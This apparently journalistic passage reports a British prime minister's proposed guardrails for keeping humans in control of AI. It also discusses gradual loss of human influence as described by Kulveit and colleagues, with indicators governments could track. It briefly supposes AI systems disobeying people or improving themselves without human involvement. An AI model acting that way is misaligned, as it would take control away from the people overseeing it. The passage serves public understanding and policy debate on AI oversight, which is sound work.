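Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on a core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants other governments to accept:

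1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

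The first guardrail would help if an AI system disobeyed people or did something they had not intended. It would help less with the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which every system works as its owner intended and people still lose influence. Burnham's statement that elected governments should shape AI's future is more relevant to that problem, but it relies on elections continuing to restrain governments.

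Governments could also watch for the slower loss of control directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI systems mostly make and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A government could also track how many soldiers, police officers and tax officials it would need in order to ignore a court. If that number fell close to zero, the government might be able to ignore election results even if people still had the right to vote.
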